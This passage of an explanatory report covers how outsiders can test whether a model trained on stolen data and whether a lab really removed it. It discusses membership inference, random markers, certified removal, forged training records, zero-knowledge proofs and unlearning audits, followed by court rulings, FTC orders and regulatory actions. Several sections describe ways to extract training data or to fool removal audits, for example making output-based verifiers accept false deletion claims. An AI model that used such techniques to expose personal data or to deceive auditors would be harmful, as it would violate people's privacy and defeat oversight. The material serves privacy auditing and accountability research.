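Before the artists can demand removal, they may have to show that the model trained on their files. Extracting a long private message from the model would come close to proving it, but extraction will fail for most messages. For those, the artists need membership inference. The simplest version measures the model's error on the item, which tends to be lower for text the model trained on. Other versions use only the least likely tokens, or adjust for how far ordinary compression software can shrink the text, since simple text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it.

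Wei and colleagues ran four such tests on the largest Hubble model. For items planted once, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. At 64 copies it was about 0.99 or higher. These are the scores of the best test in each case:

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
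| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are more reliable than most because Wei and colleagues chose at random which items to plant. An older benchmark, WikiMIA, compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff. Later researchers found that they could tell the two groups apart using only dates and similar clues.

A high AUC describes a test's average performance, but a client wants to know about one particular message. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that a test should be judged by how many training items it catches while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 items from outside the training set. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard. The paper's own test was ten times as powerful at such low false-positive rates, but it needs reference models to show how the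 model's error on an item depends on having trained on it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor facing a single deployed model can't train these reference models.

The artists could try to make up for weak evidence on each message by pooling all of them. Suppose they compare 10,000 stolen messages with 10,000 messages that the model can't have seen, and get an AUC of 0.55. If the messages are independent, that is about twelve standard errors above chance, too much to be luck. But the result could easily come from some other difference between the two groups. For example, if the comparison messages are two years newer, they may mention different games, prices and websites.

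Zhang, Das and colleagues make a broader version of this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To accuse a lab credibly, the artists have to know the test's false positive rate, meaning how often it would flag a model that had not trained on the files. Measuring this directly would take many models trained the same way without the files, and nobody outside the lab can train those. Testing one model on many other messages doesn't measure the same thing, because the model might by chance behave oddly on one stolen message and normally on every comparison message. The test would then make no errors on the comparison messages and still be wrong about the stolen one.

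Unpublished messages by the same artist seem like a better comparison. But once a leak is public, people may quote and discuss it, and a model trained only on that discussion could predict the leaked messages better than the unpublished ones. The same doubts apply if a lab compares stolen messages with later ones by the same artist, though a lab that can search its own corpus has less need for a statistical test.

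### Planted markers

The false positive rate becomes easy to calculate if the data contains something random. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to every article. Suppose a commission site had done this with its messages. To test a model, the artists would measure its error on the true number and on every other possible number in the same position, then rank them all. If they count a place among the best k as proof, then

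false positive rate ≤ k / 1,000,000,000

A model that never trained on the message has no information about which number is the true one, so that number is equally likely to land at any rank, however oddly the model behaves otherwise. The test doesn't need to cover all billion numbers. If an accusation requires the true number to rank above 999,999 random alternatives, the chance of a false accusation is one in a million.

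A model may not memorize a number that appeared only once in its training data, and the Hubble models never produced a random ID code when given only a person's name. But markers also solve the problem with pooling evidence across messages. If 10,000 messages each have their own random number, a model that wasn't trained on them should rank the true numbers at the 50th percentile on average, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. An average two points better would be about seven standard errors from chance, and differences in the messages' style or age couldn't explain it.

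Someone has to add the markers before the theft and keep a record showing that they were random. Few small websites have reason to do this. Some may have usable markers by accident, such as randomly generated order codes or file names, but consecutive order numbers would not work because a model can guess them. Thieves or reposters may also remove the markers.

Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest watermarks for drawings. These are faint patterns that an owner can later test for with a known error rate. An artist who puts the same watermark on public and private drawings could show that a model trained on the drawings, but not that any of them came from the leak. To show that, the artist would need to put a separate mark on the private files.

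Markers can also expose a false claim of removal. If the true numbers still rank unusually high after the lab says it has removed the messages, the model retains some information from them. An average rank that has returned to the middle is weaker evidence of removal, because the model may have lost a number but retained the address next to it.

### Certified removal

For a few kinds of model, a lab can prove mathematically that its correction works. Certified removal is a relaxed form of exact unlearning. Take any set T of possible weights. The probability that the corrected model's weights fall in T has to be nearly the same as for a model retrained without the item:

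P(corrected in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained in T) + δ

P(retrained in T) ≤ e^ε × P(corrected in T) + δ

Both lines must hold for every T. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, this is exact unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of retrained models as corrected can correctly flag at most about 1.1 percent of corrected models. With ε = 5, the same calculation gives 148 percent, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100 percent.

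The standard method works for simple linear models. The lab adds random noise to the training objective. To remove an item later, it estimates how the best weights would change without that item and makes that change. The estimate is slightly off, but the noise hides the error if it is small enough, which the lab has to prove.

That proof assumes that the training error has a single lowest point, with known limits on how it curves around that point. The training error of a large neural network has no single lowest point, and the possible effect of one early item on later training steps grows too quickly for a useful bound. Noise strong enough to hide that effect would ruin the model. Some labs could certify only the last layer of a network, but the certificate would not cover what the earlier layers learned from a message. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no useful certificate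 for removing a web page from a large language model after ordinary training.

A lab can also add noise throughout training so that no single item affects the weights much. This is differential privacy, and it gives protection before anyone asks for removal. According to *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), it limits any membership inference test to

true positive rate / false positive rate ≤ e^ε

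The protection weakens when an item is repeated, because a guarantee of ε for one copy becomes 16ε for 16 copies. With ε = 0.5, the ratio is at most 1.65 for a message posted once but could reach nearly 3,000 for one posted on 16 mirror sites.

A deletion certificate, where one exists, describes a procedure, so an outsider who receives the model's weights still has to find out whether the lab followed it.

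### The forging argument

It might seem that an auditor could settle this by examining the weights, or by checking the lab's training records step by step. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that neither is enough. Their argument has five steps:

1. A training step uses a batch only through its average gradient. If two batches have the same average gradient, they lead to the same new weights.

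2. Different batches can have nearly the same average gradient. In a model with one weight, a stolen message with a gradient of 6 and two lawful ones with gradients of 1 and 2 have an average of 3. So do three lawful messages with gradients of 2, 3 and 4. In a real model, billions of such numbers have to match at once, but large batches help because their averages cluster around the average for the whole corpus. The chance that a batch's gradient lies at least a distance r from that overall average is at most σ²/(b × r²), where b is the batch size and σ² measures how much the gradients of single items vary.

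3. An auditor who repeats a training step can't insist on a perfect match, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The auditor has to accept some small error.

4. The lab has the full record of its own training run. For every step that used the stolen message, it can leave the weights before and after as they are and list a lawful batch in place of the real one.

5. The edited record describes a run that never used the message and ends in exactly the weights that the lab released. Each step passes the auditor's check. Neither the weights nor a record of this kind can therefore prove that the message is gone.

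Thudi and colleagues conclude that if unlearning is defined by a model's weights alone, the same model would count as both unlearned and not unlearned, and a lab could meet the definition by doing nothing. The only useful claim a lab can make is that it ran a particular algorithm, and someone must be able to check that it did. This also applies to retraining and certified removal.

The researchers also tested the method on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For a training step that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one that most closely reproduced the step. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights differed from the real ones by about one millionth. Even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the difference stayed below one ten-thousandth.

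Those small errors are less impressive than they look, because replacing one image in a large batch hardly changes the training step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of 1,000, each image's gradient was multiplied by only 0.00001. The better test is whether the error is larger than ordinary rounding noise. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that forged batches from existing methods had errors too large to escape notice. A perfect forgery would require solving a system of linear equations. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that in linear regression, the points that could exactly replace a given data point are so rare that a randomly drawn point would have zero probability of being one. Approximate substitutes are also tightly limited.

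These replies weaken step 4 for known methods, but they don't show that weights can prove deletion. The main theorem in the forging paper also falls short of a practical attack. It proves that almost any dataset is part of some larger one that entirely different data can imitate to within any chosen error, if the lab can pick its batch size and collect unlimited new data. It doesn't establish whether a given lab could practically forge its own records.

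The probabilistic definition of exact unlearning also still holds, because it compares procedures rather than single sets of weights. A lab that wants its account to be believed could publish a hash of the cleaned corpus and the random seed for its batch order before it starts retraining, so that it could not choose convenient batches afterward. And a forged training record that omits a long private message from the leak won't be convincing if someone can get the model to write that message out.

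### Cryptographic proofs of training

Cryptography can make such advance promises binding without forcing the lab to show its data. The lab first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes a dataset or a set of weights without revealing it. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which would let an auditor verify that the committed weights came from running a given algorithm on the committed dataset, without learning anything else. To cover deletion, the lab would also prove that no file in that dataset matches the hashes of the stolen files. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a framework for verifiable unlearning with defenses against two known ways of forging batches.

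Such a proof would answer the forging argument, because the lab could no longer swap batches after the fact. But it would still leave several gaps for the artists:

- The proof covers only files on the list, so the lab could honestly prove that it left out every one of them and still have trained on a paraphrase with Dana's address.

- The dataset may include text that an older model wrote after training on the stolen messages.

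- A proof about the new model doesn't show that the lab destroyed the old one, or its copies of the files. No calculation can prove that a copy doesn't exist somewhere else.

- The lab may serve customers a different model from the one it committed to. Separate proofs can show that a committed model produced a given answer, but the lab would have to supply one for each answer.

The larger obstacle is computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image network by current standards. Proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Certifying that a lab trained with differential privacy can take around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. Other early protocols handle little more than logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical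 models.

Liang and colleagues avoid this work by proving much less. In their protocol, the lab commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses any texts, so it can't adjust the model to them. The lab then proves the committed model's error on those texts, and the work this takes doesn't depend on how long training took. For the parts of the calculation that the team measured, using texts of 512 tokens, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

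This certifies how the model scores on a text, not whether it trained on it, so the problem of the false positive rate remains. But it could be quite useful when combined with planted markers. An auditor could demand proven scores for a message with its true random number and for 999 copies with different numbers. At 131 seconds each, the 1,000 scores would take about 36 hours to prove. The artists would get a test with a known error rate, and they wouldn't have to trust the lab to report its scores honestly.

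### Comparing the model before and after

Most audits of unlearning use an easier test, such as checking the model's answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, November 2026) found that a provider could get verifiers that rely on outputs to accept a false claim of removal about 97 percent of the time, without changing the model's internal representations.

They propose looking at those representations instead. The auditor runs the original and the unlearned model on the items to be forgotten and on an equal number of similar items that should stay. Four measurements then show how the model's handling of each item has changed:

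- which internal units respond strongly to it;
- how far its representation has moved;
- whether its nearest neighbors among other items are still the same;
- whether it still sits close to items of its own kind.

The auditor shuffles the labels "forget" and "retain" many times to see what differences chance alone produces. The claim passes only if at least two of the four measurements show a clearly larger change for the forgotten items.

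This check was right in 98.9 percent of cases when the request covered a whole category of pictures and in 94.9 percent when it covered individual pictures. It also rejected more than 99 percent of deceptive submissions. But it still accepted the claim 65 percent of the time when the developer had removed only three quarters of the individual pictures on the list. If the same rate applied, a lab that left a quarter of the stolen archive in its model could pass about two times in three.

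The check may not carry over to other kinds of models, since Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The auditor also needs both versions of the model and software that reports their activations accurately. A more basic problem is that a model's representation of a fact can change without the fact being deleted. The check did reject most models whose representations had changed through further training that strengthened their memory of the items. But a model treated with RMU might well pass, because RMU scrambles activations and leaves facts that retraining can recover.

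The other November paper, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), judged eleven unlearning methods for language models by whether the model forgets what it should (forgetting), keeps what it should (retention), hides from outsiders which data the lab removed (leakage), and gives the lab evidence of the removal (auditability). No method did well on all four. NPO, UNDIAL and PDU failed only on retention. DPO, which here teaches the model to answer "I don't know," failed only on leakage, because such answers make the removed topics easy to spot. Gradient ascent failed on forgetting, retention and auditability.

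To measure auditability, the lab compares the probability that each model gives to every token of a text:

gap = average over tokens of (log p₀ − log p₁)

where p₀ is the token's probability in the original model and p₁ its probability in the unlearned one. Suppose the models give these probabilities for the stolen address and for the museum's:

| Token | Original model | Unlearned model | Difference in logs |
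|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 60% | 0.6% | 4.61 |
| Mill | 90% | 9% | 2.30 |
| Lane | 90% | 30% | 1.10 |
| 9 | 50% | 45% | 0.11 |
| Park | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Road | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The gap is 2.67 for 14 Mill Lane, the text the lab was supposed to remove, and 0.04 for 9 Park Road, the text it was supposed to keep. With a threshold of 1, the lab can show a clear change in the first and almost none in the second. The auditability score is the AUC of this gap over many texts.

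A wide gap shows that the lab did something to the right text, but not that the address is gone, because a model trained only not to output it would produce the same numbers. An honest lab can also fail this audit. If the original model was trained on a message only once and barely memorized it, a model retrained without the message gives it nearly the same probability, so there is almost no gap. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate removal to an outside observer.

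The first part of their remedy is further training, which widens a gap that is too small toward a target of 6, where the average token is about 400 times less likely than before. This makes the audit easier to pass by training on the audit's own measure, a practice that made recovery worse in tests by Song and colleagues. It also makes the removed data easier for outsiders to notice. The second part hides the data from them by having the original model write the answers and using the unlearned model only for comparison. If a draft answer has too wide a gap, the system discards it and has the original model write another without the telltale words, up to three times.

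On the largest TOFU forget set, this raised the average leakage score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.75 to 0.99, where 1 is best. On MUSE's news articles, the average retention score fell from 0.57 to 0.38. For the artists, the main problem is that every answer still comes from a model trained on the stolen messages. The lab has to keep using those weights, and the unlearned model works as an elaborate output filter.

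### What removal can give away

The gap between the old and new versions of a model can help a lab show that it deleted data, but it can also help outsiders find what was removed. Anyone who can query both versions can look for text that is likely under the old one but not the new one. In their review of earlier work, Tiwary and colleagues report that people can reconstruct deleted text this way, and can learn even more with access to both sets of weights. They warn that using their own method on open-weight models would carry severe privacy risks because it deliberately widens the gap.

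Sometimes the updated version of a model is enough to reveal a deletion, even without the earlier version for comparison. If the model answers questions about every client except one, or produces gibberish when given her name, that suggests that somebody asked for her data to be removed and that the lab once had it.

Better unlearning does not protect against someone who kept the original model. If that model had memorized Dana's address, even a perfectly retrained model will differ from it on exactly that text, so comparing the two could expose the address. Certified removal has the same limit, because it only makes the corrected model resemble a retrained one. Training the original model with differential privacy does help, because the model then depends very little on any single message.

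Removal can even expose an address that was safe before. Suppose the old model gives Dana's house number a probability of 2 percent and several other numbers about the same, so nobody could pick out the right one. The lab then runs a targeted method that lowers the probability of the true number to 0.01 percent and barely affects the others. Someone who compares the two versions can identify her number because it is the only one that has become 200 times less likely.

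A lab can reduce the risk by combining many removals with its ordinary updates and withdrawing the old version on the day it releases the new one. It can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. If the current model barely memorized a message, leaving that message out of the next model trained from scratch is therefore probably safer than correcting the current one.

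## Deletion orders, rulings and settlements

Nobody outside a lab can yet prove that a large model has forgotten a stolen message, but courts and regulators have had to deal with unlawfully obtained training data. They have usually sought deletion of the files and accepted a company's written statement that it had deleted them. Most of the trained models stayed in use. The clearest exceptions come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

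### FTC orders to destroy models

Between 2019 and 2023, the FTC required at least four companies to destroy improperly obtained data and the algorithms they had built with it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making wrongdoers hand over their profits.

| Company and year | Data | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles collected through a personality quiz app | The data and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
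| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos that people stored in its app | The files of users who had closed their accounts, and face recognition models built without users' consent |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Personal data of children under 13 who used a weight-loss app | Data collected without parents' permission, and any models or algorithms built with it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Pictures of shoppers, used in a system that looked for suspected shoplifters | The pictures and any models or algorithms derived from them |

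The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving people about face recognition and about keeping files from deactivated accounts. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* singled out the deletion of the models as an important step in its own right. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it could have kept using what its models had learned from them.

Destroying a model is much cruder than unlearning, but if the company destroys every copy, no model remains to test for recoverable data. The FTC also didn't have to show that a model had memorized any particular face, only that the company had used the data to build the model.

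The FTC relied on paperwork to check compliance. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury, but nobody had to test whether the statement was true. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt before the FTC issued its order, so that order may have had little practical effect.

It would be hard to apply the same remedy to a large general-purpose model. The companies in the table had built fairly specialized systems, and they had collected or used the data improperly themselves. In the hypothetical case, a regulator would probably hesitate to make the lab delete a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars because one item in 100,000 was stolen. The lab may have crawled that item without knowing it was stolen.

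### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC's most relevant case of 2026 concerns the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 gave the face recognition company Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reported that OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai and that Clarifai's founder had asked for the data. The companies had no formal agreement, and OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out such a transfer. The FTC filed its complaint and a proposed settlement on March 30, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*.

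The settlement bars OkCupid and its parent company, Match Group, from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) quotes the FTC as calling this ban permanent, while The Next Web reports that it lasts 20 years. The FTC didn't impose a fine because it can't do so for a first offense of this kind. Lawyers at Venable noted that the settlement also lacks the compliance program that many earlier FTC privacy orders required.

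Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with anyone else. The assurance about the models is probably weaker, since PetaPixel describes the certificate to the FTC as covering only the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and neither outlet reports that the agency ordered the company to delete anything.

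The deletion happened about twelve years after the transfer. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and The Next Web points out that licensed copies or models derived from them could still exist elsewhere.

The FTC has required companies to destroy models in the past, but in a 2026 case the deletion seems to have happened without such an order. This was the agency's first privacy case under its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices since Andrew Ferguson became chair. It is weak evidence that the FTC has stopped ordering companies to delete models, because it is a single case and the company holding the models was not a defendant.

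Clarifai's case is closer than Everalbum's to that of a lab with stolen data. Clarifai held pictures that the people in them had never agreed to share, and it got them from someone who had no right to pass them on. But it had asked for the pictures and received them in one delivery, so it should have been able to work out which models it had trained on them. That would be harder for a lab whose crawler had picked up a repost of stolen data.

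### The Anthropic book settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed books before fees and costs. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

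Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy the original files from both collections and every copy derived from them. The deadline is August 19, 2026, 30 days after final judgment. Anthropic may keep books that it scanned, and copies made from the scans, even if the same title was also in a pirate collection. Because the duty to delete depends on a file's source rather than its contents, Anthropic needs records that distinguish pirated copies from scanned ones. A lab would need similar records if it had obtained an artist's finished commission from both a public portfolio and the leak.

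The settlement clause requires Anthropic to certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has destroyed the pirated files, but it gives them no right to inspect the company's systems. It also exempts files that Anthropic must preserve by law or court order. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who had opted out of the settlement. The pirated files may be evidence in those suits, in which case Anthropic might have to keep them for years.

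Three appeals followed the approval. According to Writer Beware, two came from law firms that want a share of the legal fees. A class member filed the third on August 31, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of books without a registered copyright, among other things. As Writer Beware describes them, none is about destroying files or models.

The deletion clause does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. Instead, the company declares that no part of either pirate collection was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models. One objector asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to have AI models deleted, but the court overruled this and requests for licensing schemes and source attribution as beyond the scope of the settlement. The judge did count the destruction of the files as a benefit to the authors,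 which the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* also highlighted.

If the declaration is true, the released models had nothing from these files to forget. But it covers only two collections, and it leaves out models that Anthropic trained but never released. It could also be true even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book in the experiment, because the model could have learned the text from a scan or from copies elsewhere on the web.

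The authors gave up their claims over past training on the listed books, including claims for court orders, so they probably can no longer have a model withdrawn because of that training. They kept all claims over the models' outputs and over anything Anthropic does after August 25, 2025. An author who extracts a book from a Claude model could therefore still sue over the output.

### Whether a model is itself a copy

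If memorized text in the weights counted as a copy, an order to destroy every copy of a file might also apply to the model. Courts in London and Munich ruled differently on related questions a week apart in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests.

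On November 11, the court largely agreed, finding copyright infringement both in the model and in its outputs, as the legal blog TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains. The court prohibited further infringement, ordered OpenAI to disclose information, and left the amount of damages for later. It dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

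Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still held providers responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests that OpenAI might comply by filtering outputs, obtaining licenses, or retraining future versions, none of which amounts to destroying the model.

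A filter doesn't fit the court's reasoning very well, because it would leave the infringing copy in the weights. Taken at face value, the ruling seems to require either a license or a model that no longer contains the lyrics.

The ruling against OpenAI is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still open on July 31, 2026, when the music site laut.de reported GEMA's second victory in Munich, against the AI music company Suno (*KI-Urteil*, 2026).

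The case against Suno concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5." Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using at least one of them, "Forever Young," during development. The court barred Suno from reproducing certain works or training its model on them without permission, and ordered it to disclose the related profits. Suno can still appeal. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually settle some of these points. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges in the OpenAI case had pointed to a Hungarian case then before that court, C-250/25, which raised the same questions of interpretation.

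In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty withdrew a key part of the case during the trial, admitting there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court still had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI could not lawfully supply there, and on November 4 it held that the model was not.

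The judge accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, like a model, but held that an infringing copy must contain a reproduction of the work, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* reports the finding that training on infringing copies had altered the model's weights, but that the weights had never stored the pictures' visual information, only learned patterns and features.

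The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show a chatbot writing out the lyrics, while the High Court found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's works. Both findings fit the extraction experiments reasonably well. However, researchers did recover a few training images from an early Stable Diffusion model, so an image model's weights can hold a picture. The owner of one of those images might have a stronger case than Getty had.

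The Munich ruling may not help the artist if the stolen message was posted only once, because the artist probably couldn't show that the model's weights contain it. If 64 varied copies had made the message extractable, it would be much more like the lyrics in that ruling.

Getty's appeal could matter more to the artists. In December 2025, a High Court judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy," noting the point's "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models." Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty's reading prevails, a model trained on stolen drawings might count as an infringing copy even if it had memorized none of them. The artists would then not need to extract anything from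 it, but they would still have to show that the lab used their files.

### Promises to data protection regulators

Regulators have also sought changes without going to court. On October 8, 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the regulator originally picked eleven companies for review, partly because they used higher-risk training data. The eleventh was xAI, whose review is on hold while the ICO formally investigates the company's chatbot, Grok.

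The ten companies' changes include clearer information about how they use people's data, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO says it is monitoring whether they make these changes. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO also asks developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data and to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The ICO's concerns include growing evidence that people can extract training data, which may include email signatures, API keys and passwords.

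Neither Stan nor Poireault reports that any of the ten agreed to delete or retrain an existing model. A better request form might keep an artist's messages out of the next training corpus, but it would not change an existing model's weights unless the company also acted on them.

DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO acknowledges technical obstacles to making current training practices comply with British data protection law, and is raising them with the government. The ICO's report also takes a position on whether models may themselves contain personal data. This question is close to the one that divided the courts in Munich and London, but it is probably more useful to a client whose address is in a stolen message, because she doesn't need to own the copyright in the message.

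Ireland's Data Protection Commission got a more specific concession from X in November 2026. It had asked the company to stop training AI models on information gathered by Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which cited a POLITICO report.

The regulator was concerned about third parties whose information appears in data that the bot collects. Dana is in a similar position, because her address happened to be in the messages that thieves copied from the artist's account.

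X had trained on such information before the suspension. EconoTimes reports no deletion of the data and no change to the models trained on it. A suspension can keep more of this information out of later training, but it doesn't change the existing weights.

### How close these cases come to extortion

None of these cases involves data that extortionists planted. In most of them, the company or a business partner obtained the data, and investigators could establish where it came from. The claimants in Munich didn't need records of the data's origin, because they could point to lyrics in the chatbot's answers. After an extortion, the lab might know only that a crawler had found some files on an unfamiliar website, and most of the files would be too obscure to extract from the model. The thieves would be unlikely to obey an order against them.

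Going by the nearest precedents, a lab that learned of the theft and kept the files could realistically have to destroy them and certify their destruction, since its position would be somewhat like Anthropic's with its pirated books. An order to destroy a large model seems much less likely, unless the lab had deceived people about how it used or kept their data, as the FTC accused Everalbum of doing, or the artists could show that the model still reproduces their messages.

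The companies' assurances are also hard to check. Clarifai's deleted models are not available for testing, and nobody has published an audit of what its current models retain. If Clarifai trained a newer model on the output of a deleted one, the newer model could retain some of what the old one learned from the OkCupid photos, even if the company's statement about the old models is true.

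## What the law requires of a lab that has been told

Most of those orders and settlements came years after a company had obtained the data. A lab that hears of a theft while its model is in use has to act much sooner. Suppose the artists in the hypothetical case send the lab hashes of the 20,000 stolen files and the address of a website that reposted them. The lab now has notice, meaning that it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained the data unlawfully.

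As of early December 2026, labs in the United States, the EU and Britain appear to have no general legal duty to purge stolen data from a trained model. Their duties depend on what the data is, and several laws can apply to one archive. The commission site's source code may be a trade secret, Dana's address is personal data, and copyright protects the drawings.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can apply to a company that had no part in the theft. Under the US definitions in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person misappropriates a trade secret if they acquire it knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means such as theft. Using it without consent is also misappropriation if, at the time of use, the user knew or had reason to know that it came from a thief.

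Suppose the lab's crawler collects the stolen source code from a website in March, the lab trains a model on it in April, and the notice arrives in June. Unless something about the website indicated that the code was stolen, the lab probably did nothing wrong in March or April. If the lab trains another model on the code in July, it is using the code with knowledge of the theft. It is much less clear whether the lab "uses" the trade secret in July by running the model from April. The owner's argument is fairly strong if that model can reproduce the code, and weak if the code was one file among billions and left no measurable trace.

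Most of the archive would not qualify as a trade secret. The owner of a trade secret must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it. Dana's address has no such value. The research files that FulcrumSec claimed to have taken from Novo Nordisk would fit the definition far better.

Publication may also end the secrecy on which the claim depends. Leaked files are most likely to reach a crawler by being reposted on the open web, where competitors can also find them easily. The law is probably more useful against a lab that bought the files privately from a broker, because the files may still be secret.

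A US court can order a company to take steps to protect the secret, and can award damages for the owner's loss and the company's gain. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition. In exceptional circumstances, it can let the company keep using the secret if it pays a reasonable royalty. The owner has three years to sue from when they discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The statute also covers what US organizations do abroad, so a US company can't avoid it by training a model in another country.

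The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has a similar test of whether the user knew or ought to have known. It expressly addresses someone who acquired a secret in good faith and learned the truth later, for example from the owner's notice. A court can also order the recall or destruction of "infringing goods" that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. A model that customers use over the internet may not count as goods, and the owner of one stolen file would struggle to show that the model benefited significantly from it.

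The directive lets a court order payment instead of a ban or destruction if three conditions hold: the company neither knew nor ought to have known of the problem at the time of use, the measure would cause it disproportionate harm, and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. This might protect the April model. A lab that trained again in July could not meet the first condition for the new model.

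### Personal data

The EU's GDPR protects Dana's address even if it is neither secret nor valuable. A lab needs a lawful basis for processing it, and AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests," which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) how to weigh an AI developer's legitimate interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses. Relevant questions include whether people made the data public themselves and whether they know it is online. Dana did not publish her messages, and she may not know that anyone else did. Before the notice, the lab could argue that it took the page for an ordinary public website. After the notice, it can no longer argue that, and it is hard to see what legitimate interest in using the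 messages for a new training run would outweigh hers.

If a regulator finds that a lab trained on personal data unlawfully, it can impose a fine or temporarily limit the processing. It can also order the lab to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, it can order the lab to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. The factors the EDPB lists for this decision include the risks to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, and technical and financial feasibility. A regulator may also consider that the lab could fix the problem by retraining.

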